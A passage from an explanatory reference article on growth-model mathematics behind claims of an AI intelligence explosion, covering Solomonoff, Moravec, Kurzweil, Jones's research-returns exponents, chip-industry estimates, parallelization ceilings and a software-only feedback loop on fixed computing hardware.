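The W² law therefore blows up much sooner than the exp(W^¼) law, even though it looks like the weaker assumption. exp(W^¼) overtakes W² only when W reaches around 460,000, and by then most of the time before the singularity has passed. The integral adds up the time spent at every value of W, so a law's behaviour at small W can affect the date more than its behaviour near infinity.

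### Kurzweil's outside schedule

The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised the word "singularity" but does not expect a mathematical one. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he took computing power to be proportional to knowledge, V ∝ W, as in Moravec's weakest case. On its own this gives an exponential. He then added the resources that society devotes to computing, N, and assumed that they grow exponentially on a schedule of their own. Knowledge increases in proportion to N times V, so

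dW/dt = a e^(bt) W,

where a and b are constants. The percentage growth rate, a e^(bt), itself grows exponentially, and W is a double exponential. It stays finite at every date because the growth rate does.

Sandberg asks why resources should follow their own schedule, since knowledge presumably makes the economy richer and a richer economy can spend more on computers. He argues that any positive feedback from knowledge (W) to computing resources (N) would restore the finite-time singularity. This is true if N grows as a positive power of W, but not for every positive feedback. If doubling the world's knowledge raised spending on computing by only 7%, N would grow as W^0.1 and dW/dt would be proportional to W^1.1, so W would reach infinity in finite time. If N grew only as the logarithm of W, dW/dt would be proportional to W ln W, and there would be no finite-time singularity.

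Kurzweil reaches almost this law by a different route. He suggests that knowledge benefits from a network effect, in which the value of a network to each user grows as the logarithm of the number of users, so the total value for n users is proportional to n log n. As an example, he says that an Internet twice as large is worth somewhat more to him, but not twice as much. Bob Metcalfe had proposed that the total value grows as n², and a law of that form for knowledge would reach infinity in finite time. Kurzweil's example suggests that n² is too high for the Internet, but it doesn't show that the value to each user grows logarithmically. If that value grew as even the tenth root of the number of users, the total would grow as n^1.1, and a law of that form for knowledge would also reach infinity in finite time.

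His main reason for rejecting powers above 1 is that infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy. But his own curve, a double exponential, also passes every finite limit. At the starting rate used for the powers above, y(1 + ln y) exceeds 10^50 after only 27 years. Both laws must therefore fail at some point in a finite world, but this does not settle which fits better before then.

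He also says that past trends match a double exponential, with computing power doubling every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle of it and every year by 2005. These three rounded figures don't favour his law over a hyperbola. If they are about fifty years apart, the doubling time fell linearly, as it does in hyperbolic growth, and would reach zero in the 2050s if the trend continued. A double exponential would require the growth rate to rise by the same factor in each half-century, but it rose by a factor of 1.5 and then by 2.

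Rising growth rates are weak evidence for either law. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continued, the measure would follow exp(0.05t²), with t in months. This function grows faster than any exponential but slower than a double exponential, and it is finite at every date.

### Faster researchers instead of more of them

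Yudkowsky's 1996 argument, which Chalmers adopts as the speed explosion, also fits this scheme. A fixed group of artificial researchers runs on the hardware it designs, so its output is proportional to computing speed, x. The percentage growth rate of x is then proportional to x, so dx/dt is proportional to x². In Solomonoff's model, where only newly bought machines benefit from an improvement, the exponent for x is 1.5.

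If the doubling time starts at two years, this equation reaches infinity after 2.9 years. Yudkowsky's series, 2 + 1 + ½ and so on, gives four years because the designers in his model get faster machines only after each doubling is complete.

Whether there is a singularity also depends on whose clock one uses. Speed doubles every two years of the designers' own time, so by their clock it grows exponentially forever. On the calendar, each of their years takes less and less time, so infinitely many of them fit before a fixed date, and speed becomes infinite by then. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) asks whether anyone would notice. If everything in a virtual society speeds up equally, its members may feel no change. Outsiders could record events and study them in slow motion for a while, but they would fall further and further behind until their recording equipment could no longer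 keep up. Hutter doubts that they would still connect what they saw with intelligence.

Chalmers stipulates that greater speed alone does not count as greater intelligence. A pure speed explosion therefore produces an unlimited amount of human-level thinking by a finite date. Computer speed can keep doubling this way only if human-level thinking is enough for every further step of chip design.

As soon as Yudkowsky put the argument to a mailing list, the economist Robin Hanson objected in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110* (Hanson, 1996) that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky had yet to show why it should double every two subjective years. William Kitchen (1996), replying under the same subject line, thought the argument could still hold despite Hanson's point about smartness, because it starts from machines that already match humans and depends only on speed after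 that.

Kitchen agreed about the subjective years, with good reason. Keeping the doubling time at two years had taken a growing amount of effort and intelligence. The number of engineers had grown, they already used computers to lay out, simulate and check circuits, and each generation of machines improved those tools. Kitchen therefore expected intelligent machines to produce another exponential, perhaps with a shorter doubling time. Economists model the need for growing effort with two exponents, λ for duplicated work and β for ideas that get harder to find.

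Kitchen's evidence is a reason not to assume an exponent of 2, but it doesn't show that the true exponent is 1. Faster tools speed up only part of an engineer's work, and the rest still happens at human speed. In a later essay, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky imagined Intel's engineers having to work on computers from 1998. He couldn't say how much this would slow them down, but he thought it would be very wrong to expect progress to fall back to its 1998 pace. If he is right, faster tools made a limited difference while people designed the chips, so the record of that period is a poor guide to what happens once the designers themselves run on the chips.

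Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, called the series an illustration of positive feedback and said that it did not describe a plausible situation. He saw no justification for continuing the doubling time forever or for assuming that AIs would have exactly human abilities. He still regarded the series as a minimum case because it left out improvements in intelligence.

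### The choice of measure

All these laws require a measure of progress, and the shape of the curve depends on which measure is used. A post on the blog of Princeton CITP, a centre for information technology policy, used chess to argue against an intelligence explosion. The Elo ratings of chess programs had risen linearly for more than thirty years, even though computing power and algorithm performance had grown exponentially.

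Ord points out that Elo is a logarithmic scale of playing strength, where the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. A lead of 100 Elo points means winning about 64% of the time, or odds of 1.8 to 1, so each additional 100 points multiplies strength by 1.8. Linear growth in Elo is therefore exponential growth in strength, and the chess record can't show that exponential inputs yield only linear progress unless there is some reason to measure progress in Elo rather than strength.

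Whether there is a singularity depends much less on the scale than whether growth is super-exponential. If y passes every finite level by a certain date, so does ln y, only more slowly. For example, if dy/dt = y² and u = ln y, then du/dt = e^u, which has a singularity on the same date. By contrast, exp(0.05t²) is super-exponential, but its logarithm is only quadratic. Ord calls two measures "similar" if each grows without bound whenever the other does. If one of two similar measures has a singularity, so does the other.

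Some reasonable measures are not similar. Engineers often judge a machine by the mean time between failures. Suppose an AI system makes ten mistakes per hundred hours of work, and its developers reduce that number by one every month.

| Month | Mistakes per 100 hours | Mean time between failures | Chance of ten hours without a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 hours | 37% |
| 5 | 5 | 20 hours | 61% |
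| 8 | 2 | 50 hours | 82% |
| 9 | 1 | 100 hours | 90% |
| 10 | 0 | infinite | 100% |

The mean time between failures follows a hyperbola and becomes infinite in month ten, as the number of mistakes falls linearly to zero and reliability reaches 100%. Perfect reliability may be hard to achieve, but it is not paradoxical. Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a term from physics. The equations in Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole became infinite at both the event horizon and the centre, and physicists took decades to establish that only the infinity at the horizon came from the coordinates.

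Ord puts the time horizon, a widely used measure of AI progress, in the same class. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. Ord describes the recent growth of time horizons as exponential, or perhaps faster. Exponential growth never reaches infinity in finite time, and he argues that even an infinite horizon would mean only that a model could do the kinds of tasks in the test with perfect reliability. The model might still lack abilities that the test leaves out, and another system might solve harder problems with much less computing. He also doubts that such a measure could drive an explosion, since it is a length of time and does not directly measure how fast the next improvement arrives.

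He has a similar worry about efficiency. Unlimited computing power would solve many problems, but current training methods rely heavily on tasks where a program can check the answer. On other tasks, performance might level off no matter how much computing power was available.

In Solomonoff's model, the price of computing power, which is the inverse of computing power per dollar, falls to zero at the infinity point, and zero is a finite number. The size of the research community is harder to explain away, because if computing became free while spending continued, the budget would buy an unlimited number of researchers.

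## Diminishing returns to research: the objection and the threshold it sets

Solomonoff and Moravec both assumed that doubling the computing power used for research doubles its speed. In the mailing-list message *Re: Hans Moravec*, Hal Finney (1999) discussed Moravec's equation dW/dt = 1 + W² and doubted that this relationship could last. He expected diminishing returns, as well as "friction" losses because more and more computers and people would have to coordinate their work.

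Bill Brown, another member of the list, answered that diminishing returns would not arrive any time soon. He thought making faster computers was more like making factories efficient than like making aeroplanes fast, because computer engineers have many ways around a physical obstacle. The economist Robin Hanson complained instead that people inventing growth equations from scratch were repeating fifty years of economics. Some equations have singularities and some don't, and the best clue to the right one is how well it explains past growth.

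Hanson gave an example of how economists usually handle diminishing returns:

dY/dt = F₁^a₁ × F₂^a₂ × …

Suppose total output Y grows at a rate dY/dt proportional to the product of several factors F, such as capital, technology or population, each raised to an exponent a below 1. If the factors are computers and researchers, both with an exponent of 0.6, doubling the computers alone makes output grow 1.5 times as fast, while doubling both makes it grow 2.3 times as fast. Returns therefore diminish for each factor but increase for the two together. If computers grow in proportion to output but the number of researchers stays fixed, dY/dt is proportional to Y^0.6 and growth is slower than exponential. If computers can also do the researchers' work, both factors grow in proportion to output, dY/dt is proportional to Y^1.2, and output reaches infinity in finite time.

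Finney could therefore be right about diminishing returns without ruling out a singularity. What matters is how strong they are compared with the feedback.

### Two exponents and a threshold

Most later models of AI progress measure the strength of diminishing returns with an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. In Solomonoff's notation, it replaces the progress equation with

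d(ln x)/dt = k c^λ x^(−β).

The exponent λ represents Finney's coordination losses. Doubling the research community multiplies the speed of progress by 2^λ, which is 2 if λ = 1 but only 1.41 if λ = 0.5. The exponent β represents the growing difficulty of further improvements. If β = 0.2, each doubling of x takes a community of constant size 15% longer than the previous doubling.

Solomonoff's equation is the special case λ = 1 and β = 0. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) notes that the same case gives Paul Romer's 1990 growth model. Jones objected to Romer's model on the grounds that research effort had grown enormously over the twentieth century while economic growth had not sped up.

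Economists call Jones's theory semi-endogenous because growth comes from research inside the model but can continue at a steady rate only if the number of researchers keeps rising, which ultimately depends on population. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) likewise argues that a fixed population of automated researchers cannot sustain exponential growth. With β = 0.2, forty years of work by Solomonoff's original community would make computing about 77 times cheaper, instead of the thousand times he expected.

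In his model the community does grow, and the spending equation is still dc/dt = R x. Dividing it by the new progress equation, as before, gets rid of time:

dc/dx = (R/k) x^β c^(−λ).

Multiplying both sides by c^λ and adding up from the start, where c and x are both 1, gives

(c^(1+λ) − 1)/(1 + λ) = (R/k) (x^(1+β) − 1)/(1 + β).

Once c and x are large, the constants hardly matter, and x is proportional to c raised to the power (1 + λ)/(1 + β). Since dc/dt is proportional to x, the community then follows the law

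dc/dt ∝ c^((1+λ)/(1+β)).

A blow-up requires a power above 1, so with fixed spending it still occurs if and only if λ is greater than β. The budget R and the pace of research k affect when the blow-up occurs, but not whether it does.

The same condition is often written r > 1, where r = λ/β. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) derives it for a loop with a fixed stock of computers. Solomonoff's model has the same threshold, even though progress there improves only newly bought machines, while better software in the fixed-stock loop improves every machine at once. The thresholds match because growth exactly at the threshold is exponential, and an exponentially growing stock of machines consists mostly of recent purchases. The size of the community then keeps pace with x in both models.

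When λ = 1, r is also the number of times the technology doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. If r is above 1, the gain from each doubling of research more than offsets the extra research needed for the next.

The table below, calculated for this reference, uses Solomonoff's k and his budget of R = 0.1, with λ = 1.

| β | Years to infinity | Years until c = 100 | Rise in x by then |
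|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.0 | 10.9 | 8,700-fold |
| 0.2 | 14.6 | 14.0 | 2,200-fold |
| 0.5 | 25.8 | 20.4 | 550-fold |
| 0.9 | 147 | 32.4 | 170-fold |
| 1 | never | 36.0 | 130-fold |
| 3.4 | never | 154 | 11-fold |

Near the threshold, a small change in β greatly changes the date of the infinity point. Raising β from 0.9 to 1 removes that point but delays the hundredfold community, Solomonoff's Milestone G, by less than four years. At β = 1 the community ends up doubling every 5.3 years indefinitely. For the timing of the hundredfold community, it therefore matters less whether β is just above or just below λ than whether it is nearer 0.2 or 3.4.

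The last column falls because slower progress leaves more years to buy machines. With β = 1, the community reaches a hundred times its original size after computing has become only 130 times cheaper, but the budget has to last 36 years.

Even when β is far above λ, growth only slows to a power of the elapsed time, and both c and x eventually pass every finite level. Ord regards this as a by-product of the simple power law, which can't represent a technology that runs out of improvements because it makes returns diminish in the same way at every scale.

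### Eighteen times the researchers for the same Moore's law

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) is the best-known test of Solomonoff's assumption that progress is proportional to the number of researchers. It measures "research productivity", the growth of a technology per researcher, which stays constant if the assumption holds.

For computer chips, Bloom and colleagues measured output by the number of transistors on a chip, which had doubled about every two years since 1971, and treated this as steady growth of 35% a year. In the 2017 working-paper version, they measured input by taking the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 semiconductor equipment makers worldwide and dividing it by the average earnings of college-educated men. This gives the number of researchers the money could have hired.

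Effort measured this way rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the growth rate stayed roughly the same. Under Solomonoff's equation, growth should have become 18 times faster, and by 2014 the number of transistors on a chip should have been doubling about every six weeks.

Falling research productivity contradicts the proportional equation, but the model still has a finite-time singularity. Research productivity fell by 6.8% a year while transistor counts grew by 35%, so β is 6.8/35, or about 0.2. With λ = 1, r is about 5, far above the threshold, and the infinity point in Solomonoff's example moves from 11.0 years to 14.6.

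The result holds under other ways of counting the research. Firms such as IBM and Samsung work on many things besides processors, so Bloom and colleagues weighted each firm's spending by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors. Measured this way, research effort rose only 8-fold, implying a β of 0.14. Counting Intel alone, they found a 347-fold rise, which gives a β of 0.39. That figure is probably much too high, since Intel accounted for 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971 and had far more room to grow than the industry as a whole.

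Advances in other fields could also have helped chip designers. Bloom and colleagues point out that such help would have raised measured research productivity, so it cannot explain the fall. Research missing from the early data is a more serious worry, because the omission would exaggerate the growth in effort. Bloom and colleagues tried to limit this problem by including firms that are no longer household names, such as Fairchild.

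Their β must be converted before it can be used in Solomonoff's model, because his x is computing power per dollar, not the number of transistors on a chip, and the value of β depends on the measure. If x grows half as fast as the transistor count for the same research, its β is twice as large. If computing power per dollar doubles every four years, as in Solomonoff's price trend, research effort growing by 6.8% a year implies a β of about 0.39. The model still reaches a singularity, but in about 20 years instead of 14.6. Combining that price trend with the Intel-only count would give a β of about 0.8, close to the threshold.

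The working paper gives a β of 3.4 for the American economy as a whole. Research effort rose 23-fold from the 1930s to the 2000s, while research productivity fell 41-fold. At that rate, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant. Estimates of β range from 3.7 to 7.2 for corn, soybeans and wheat, and are around 1 or 2 for listed companies.

Chips have the lowest β of these even though their research productivity fell faster than the economy's, because the fall depends on how quickly the technology advances as well as on how quickly it gets harder to improve. Chips advanced by 35% a year and general productivity by about 1.5%, so chips went through far more doublings in the same period. Bloom and colleagues contrast chips with the speed of aeroplanes, where they suspect β is large. Brown had drawn the same contrast in 1999, without any data.

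A β of 3.4 is too high for research on general productivity to sustain an explosion by itself, since λ would have to be above 3.4. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) nevertheless concludes that the difficulty of research is very unlikely to prevent explosive economic growth. It argues that cheap enough computation could supply a rapidly growing workforce even if technology improved independently of research. Hanson's formula allows for this, because other factors can make up for weak returns to one. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend the threshold to many sectors where progress in one aids progress in others.

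### One ratio, many dates

Bloom and colleagues assumed λ = 1 and attributed the whole fall in research productivity to β, for several reasons. Less talented researchers earn less, so dividing spending by wages already allows for firms hiring the best people first. There is also no agreed value of λ to use instead. Some economists have considered values above 1, on the grounds that researchers help one another. Solomonoff's second thought about large machines, whose parts can share everything they know, is another reason to consider such values.

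A steady historical trend can't separate the two exponents. If effort and technology both grow at constant rates, Jones's equation requires

growth rate of x = (λ/β) × growth rate of research effort.

The record therefore gives the ratio r, but many pairs of λ and β fit the record equally well. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites this as the reason λ is hard to estimate for the whole economy. When Bloom and colleagues repeated their calculations with λ = 0.75, the yearly fall in research productivity for chips shrank from 6.8% to 5.1%. This lowers β to 0.15 but leaves r unchanged.

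The blow-up depends only on r, so it survives this uncertainty. The date does not. With R = 0.1, three pairs that would all produce the same steady chip record give quite different waits:

| λ | β | Years to infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 14.6 |
| 0.75 | 0.15 | 17.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 23.1 |

A lower λ delays the infinity point because adding machines to the community does less to speed up research.

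The exponents might be separable with less regular data, for example if effort jumped while the technology stayed at about the same level. Erdil and colleagues cite two surveys by Pedro Neves and Tiago Sequeira of published estimates. One found that returns diminish only weakly as the stock of ideas grows. The other found that they diminish fairly strongly as research inputs grow, which suggests that λ is well below 1.

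Erdil and colleagues are pessimistic about the data, however. Researchers often don't know which effort to count. For a computer chess program, they could count the handful of people working on the best programs or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software, and in a young field the narrow count grows much faster. Bloom and colleagues gave up on studying the falling price of light because it depended on research into generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they could not assemble a series covering all of it. Erdil and colleagues report that no measure of effort may improve the fit significantly over λ = 0, the assumption that effort makes no difference. Nobody believes that assumption, so the failure to reject it shows how weakly the data constrain λ. The same problem affects estimates of r for software.

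The value of λ may also depend on how fast the community grows. Bloom and colleagues suggest that doubling research within a single year would cause more duplication than doubling it gradually. Their chip data cover a period in which effort took about ten years to double. In Solomonoff's model with λ = 1 and β = 0.2, the community grows from 100 to 200 times its original size in about three months, and later doublings are even faster. A value of λ that fits the chip data could therefore be much too high for growth this fast.

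### A ceiling on parallel research

A more basic problem with Jones's equation is that, whenever λ is above zero, it allows a large enough research community to make progress at any speed. With λ = 0.5, for example, a million times as many researchers would make research a thousand times faster. Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, rejects this in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). He imagines a factory that makes robots. However many of today's engineers joined the team, they couldn't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

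Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on the amount of research that people or machines can usefully do at once. The ceiling depends on what he calls parallelization technology, the tools for dividing work, coordinating it and combining the results. A good simulator of the factory, for instance, would let engineers test many changes side by side. Effective research is the smaller of the available effort and the ceiling, so researchers above the ceiling add nothing until the tools improve.

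The outcome then depends on how fast the ceiling rises:

- If it rises at least as fast as the research effort, the usual threshold still applies.
- If it rises more slowly than the effort but faster than the technological frontier, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but growth does not keep accelerating.

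Suppose that in Solomonoff's model λ = 1, β = 0.2 and R = 0.1, and that the ceiling starts at the size of the original community and rises as x^μ. If μ is 0.6 or more, the community never hits the ceiling, and the infinity point comes after 14.6 years as before. With μ = 0.4, it comes after 29 years. With μ = 0.2, the gains from a higher ceiling exactly offset the growing difficulty of research, and x doubles every four years forever. If the ceiling started ten times higher, x would eventually double about every five months, but there would still be no singularity.

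This changes what one can infer from past growth. In the standard model, if a technology has grown faster than the effort behind it, r is above 1, so full automation leads to an explosion. In Trammell's model, the outcome in that case also depends on the ceiling. Both models rule out an explosion on a fixed stock of computers if algorithms have improved more slowly than research effort has grown.

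The chip record doesn't show how fast the ceiling rose. Transistor counts grew by 35% a year and research effort by 6.8%. If the ceiling had always been just high enough for that effort, it would have risen as about the 0.2 power of the transistor count, the value that prevents an explosion in the example above. If it had risen much faster, the record would look the same, because the spare capacity would have gone unused. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit. If so, there is little historical evidence about the limit that would matter after automation.

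Trammell argues that adding chips can't remove the ceiling by running every possible experiment at once. Even if each parameter of a ten-trillion-parameter model were a single bit, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models, far too many even to store. Realistic research programmes are limited too, because some steps in a training run have to wait for earlier ones. Extra chips allow more runs but can't shorten that chain. A million researchers also need a million useful things to do, and they have to learn from one another's results.

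Artificial researchers can coordinate more easily than people in some ways. A new copy can start with everything its predecessor knew, and copies can share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects this to raise the ceiling sharply, though perhaps only once, when machines take over from people. But current copies also tend to think alike, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers to eventually make AI teams more varied. He also notes that AI systems could speed up research by becoming more intelligent, which a ceiling on numbers does not directly limit.

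*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests a softer version of the same idea. A growing population of AI researchers could start with the tasks that are easiest to divide, leaving those that are harder to divide for researchers added later, so λ would fall as the population grew. For chips, with β around 0.2, λ could fall well below 1 before growth stopped accelerating.

Trammell says hardly anyone has studied how quickly the ceiling moves. He proposes giving increasingly large teams of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and measuring how far each team gets in a fixed time. This would show when additional agents mostly duplicate work. Repeating the experiment with better coordination tools would show how far the ceiling can rise. The experiment would have to separate the limits of working in parallel from the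 growing difficulty of finding further improvements, because the two are mixed together in the historical record.

### Are ideas getting harder to find, or is research spread thinner?

Second-wave endogenous growth models are the main rival to Jones's explanation for steady growth despite rising research effort. Trammell describes them in a forum post, *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*. In these models, a constant research effort on one product improves it exponentially forever, as in Solomonoff's original equation. When the population grows, entrepreneurs develop more products and the effort on each stays the same, so total research rises without any single product improving faster. Alwyn Young proposed the first such model in *Growth Without Scale Effects* (1998), where more profitable innovation can lead to a wider variety of solutions to similar problems.

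Bloom and colleagues studied individual products partly to test this idea. If research were only spreading across more products, the effort needed to improve one product at a steady rate should not have risen, but it did in almost every case they studied. Trammell doesn't think this settles the matter. He cites an argument by Philippe Aghion and colleagues that entrepreneurs may abandon a product when it becomes too hard to improve and replace it with a new one that has more room for improvement. Research on old products could then become less productive even if research as a whole did not.

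Solomonoff's model, though, depends on computing getting cheaper. If chips get harder to improve, easy research on an unrelated product doesn't help. A replacement helps only if it lowers the cost of computing, as transistors did when they replaced vacuum tubes.

Trammell found that in nearly all second-wave models, concentrating the same researchers on fewer and fewer products makes growth accelerate, because growth depends on research effort per product. Taken literally, the models imply that an economy could produce infinite output in an arbitrarily short time by shrinking its range of products quickly enough. His working paper, *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026), calculates that under standard assumptions, even permanently returning to the variety of goods available in early modern times would be worth as much as a roughly hundredfold increase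 in the level of consumption. Any country, or even a large firm, could have tried something similar, and it is hard to believe that everyone overlooked such a gain.

Young's model avoids this result by assuming that extra researchers on the same product achieve very little. In the extreme case, there is a maximum rate at which any product can improve, however many researchers work on it. Trammell applies that limit to a fully automated economy, where robots would build more robots at an ever faster rate. Output would grow as a double exponential at most, with no singularity. Under Solomonoff's fixed budget, the same limit would keep both computing power per dollar and the research community from growing faster than exponentially.

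The other possibility is that the models are right and economies have wasted research by spreading it over far too many products. Automated researchers could then produce hyperbolic growth merely by coordinating on a narrow range of products, even if they were no more numerous or intelligent than earlier generations of human researchers. Trammell finds this much less plausible. The working paper also calls the assumption of severely diminishing returns empirically questionable, and concludes that spreading research over more products is not the main reason growth has failed to accelerate.

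Other possible causes of the long fall in research productivity include red tape and research aimed at protecting existing profits. Trammell's best guess is that the growing difficulty of finding new ideas accounts for most of the fall, but not all. If this holds for chips, a β of 0.2 overstates how quickly they get harder to improve, and automated researchers who avoided the other obstacles would be further past the threshold than the historical record suggests.

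## The loop in software, with a fixed stock of computers

In Solomonoff's model, artificial researchers multiply because computers get cheaper and somebody keeps buying them. The current debate centres on a version of the loop that requires no new computers. An AI company uses the AI systems running on its existing computers to do its research. These systems improve their own software, so the same computers can run more researchers, or better ones.

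This loop could run much faster than a hardware loop. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out that a company can use a better AI system in its own research almost immediately, while better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson count everything except the hardware as software: the network's structure, the training method, the data, and the prompts and tools around the finished model. They hold hardware fixed to see what this loop could do by itself, but don't expect it to stay fixed in reality.

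### From better software to more researchers

Let S be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much AI work a given stock of computers yields, and let C be the number of computers. If AI systems do all the research, the research workforce is

L = C × S.

Doubling S doubles the workforce without a single new chip. Jones's equation, with software as the technology, is

dS/dt = a L^λ S^(1−β),

where a is a constant. Replacing L with C × S gives

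dS/dt = a C^λ S^(1+λ−β).

Since C is constant, dS/dt is proportional to S^(1 + λ − β). S reaches infinity in finite time if λ is greater than β, which is the same condition as before, r > 1. With λ = 1 and β = 0, the exponent is 2, as in the speed explosion. The exponent for computing power per dollar in Solomonoff's model is 1.5.

The percentage growth rate of S is proportional to S^(λ−β). Each doubling of S therefore makes growth 2^(λ−β) times as fast, and the next doubling takes 2^(−(λ−β)) times as long as the last. If the first one takes a time d, all of them together take

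T = d / (1 − 2^(−(λ−β))).

The weak point of the derivation is L = C × S. It holds exactly if S measures how efficiently a system of fixed ability runs, since halving the computing power each copy needs lets a company run twice as many copies. Much software progress instead lets a company train a more capable system on the same computers. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers also grows in proportion to this training efficiency, and call the assumption potentially questionable. Nobody knows how many mediocre researchers it takes to match one excellent one, or whether any number would be enough.

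### Nineteen months to infinity

Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to double training efficiency.

| Doublings of S | Value of S | Months since the start | Length of the latest doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
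| 1 | 2 | 4.5 | 4.5 months |
| 2 | 4 | 7.9 | 3.4 months |
| 4 | 16 | 12.6 | 2 months |
| 6 | 64 | 15.2 | 5 weeks |
| 9 | 512 | 17.3 | 16 days |
| 20 | 1 million | 18.9 | 19 hours |
| No limit | no finite value | 19.0 | – |

Chan and colleagues calculate that progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months. This takes about 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine to simplify the sum. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) study a randomly timed version of the model in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*. They extend the sum to infinitely many doublings and get 19.00 months. If 4.5 months instead describes the growth rate at the very start, the first doubling takes only 3.94 months, because growth speeds up while it is under way, and the total falls to 16.65 months. They offer both totals as illustrations, not forecasts.

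The two exponents are averages of the central estimates for three fields of AI research in Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). A λ of 1.40 is strange because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas most economists expect extra researchers to duplicate some of each other's work. Ho and Whitfill call values above 1 unrealistic. They attribute these values to the data, which can't separate the two exponents, and hope that the ratio r is more trustworthy.

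The ratio here is 1.39, but the date depends on the difference between the exponents. In the next table, λ is lower, while r and the first doubling time of 4.5 months stay fixed.

| λ | β | Each doubling compared with the last | Months until progress is ten times as fast | Months to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 76% | 17 | 19 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 82% | 23 | 26 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 91% | 44 | 49 |

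So even if r is right, the wait could easily be twice as long as the published exponents imply.

The assumed starting pace could instead be too slow. A first doubling of 4.5 months is today's pace, which assumes that replacing the human researchers makes no difference at first. Chan and colleagues expect a large difference. They estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) per day, and that a day of a researcher's work takes about 500,000. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million, whereas the leading companies employ thousands. If replacing the human researchers made progress eight times faster from the first day, the times in every row of the table would shrink by a factor of eight.

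### Measuring the returns to software research

Estimates of r for software use the same comparison as the estimate for computer chips. If software has improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown, r is above 1. Both software improvement and research effort are hard to measure.

Eth and Davidson collected estimates of the first. All but one measure how much less computing a system needs to reach the same performance.

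| Field | How long efficiency took to double |
|---|---|
| Image recognition, 2012–2019 (training) | 16 months |
| Image recognition, 2012–2017 (running) | 15 months |
| Machine translation (training) | 4 and 6 months, from two analyses |
| The board game Go (training) | 4 months |
| The video game Dota (training) | 25 days |
| Language models, 2012–2023 (training) | 8 months, with a range of 5 to 14 |
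| Language models since late 2021 (cost of running) | 3.6 months |

They put most weight on language models and settled on six months, roughly midway between the two figures. The slower figure leaves out improvements made after the main training, such as fine-tuning and better prompts, while the faster one includes cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins, which are not software improvements. As a check, they looked at algorithms outside AI, where progress has been far more uneven. On large problems, nearly half of the families of algorithms had hardly improved in several decades, while about a quarter had doubled their efficiency more than once a year on average.

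They measured research effort by the number of human researchers in each field, and concluded that it had probably grown more slowly than software had improved. If software doubles every six months, the number of researchers would have to double every six months too to bring r down to 1.

Their evidence draws heavily on the 2024 work of Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, who developed a statistical method for estimating Jones's exponents from patchy data. They found that returns above the threshold were possible, but the evidence was mixed across fields. Ho and Whitfill applied the same method in November 2025. They measured research input by counting published papers in computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error) and language processing, reasoning that more productive researchers write more papers. For output, they had only each field's average rate of improvement,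 so they had to assume that software had improved at a constant rate.

Their central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Language models have the highest estimate, with a 90% range from 1.07 to 3.21. The ranges for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09) and reinforcement learning (0.38 to 2.71) extend well below 1. Chan and colleagues take their numbers from this work, so the published estimates are much less independent of one another than they would appear in a list.

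Counting papers in one field misses ideas that come from another. For example, many language models use "residual connections", shortcuts that let information skip layers of a network, and the idea owes a lot to work on computer vision. But adding all of computer vision to the count would include thousands of papers irrelevant to language. Ho and Whitfill suspect that a count limited to the leading companies underestimates r, because academic research has probably grown more slowly and including it would lower the measured growth of effort. But academic ideas may be less useful, because nobody can be sure they will work on the largest models.

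A more worrying bias is in the opposite direction. Software improved while companies were also using far more computing power, and some improvements give large gains only at that scale. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, improves large training runs much more than small ones. An analysis that attributes the whole gain to software will overstate what researchers could achieve with a fixed stock of computers. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also list omitted factors that would raise r, including progress after the main training and the possibility that a more capable researcher contributes more than the linear assumption allows.

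### Computers as a second input

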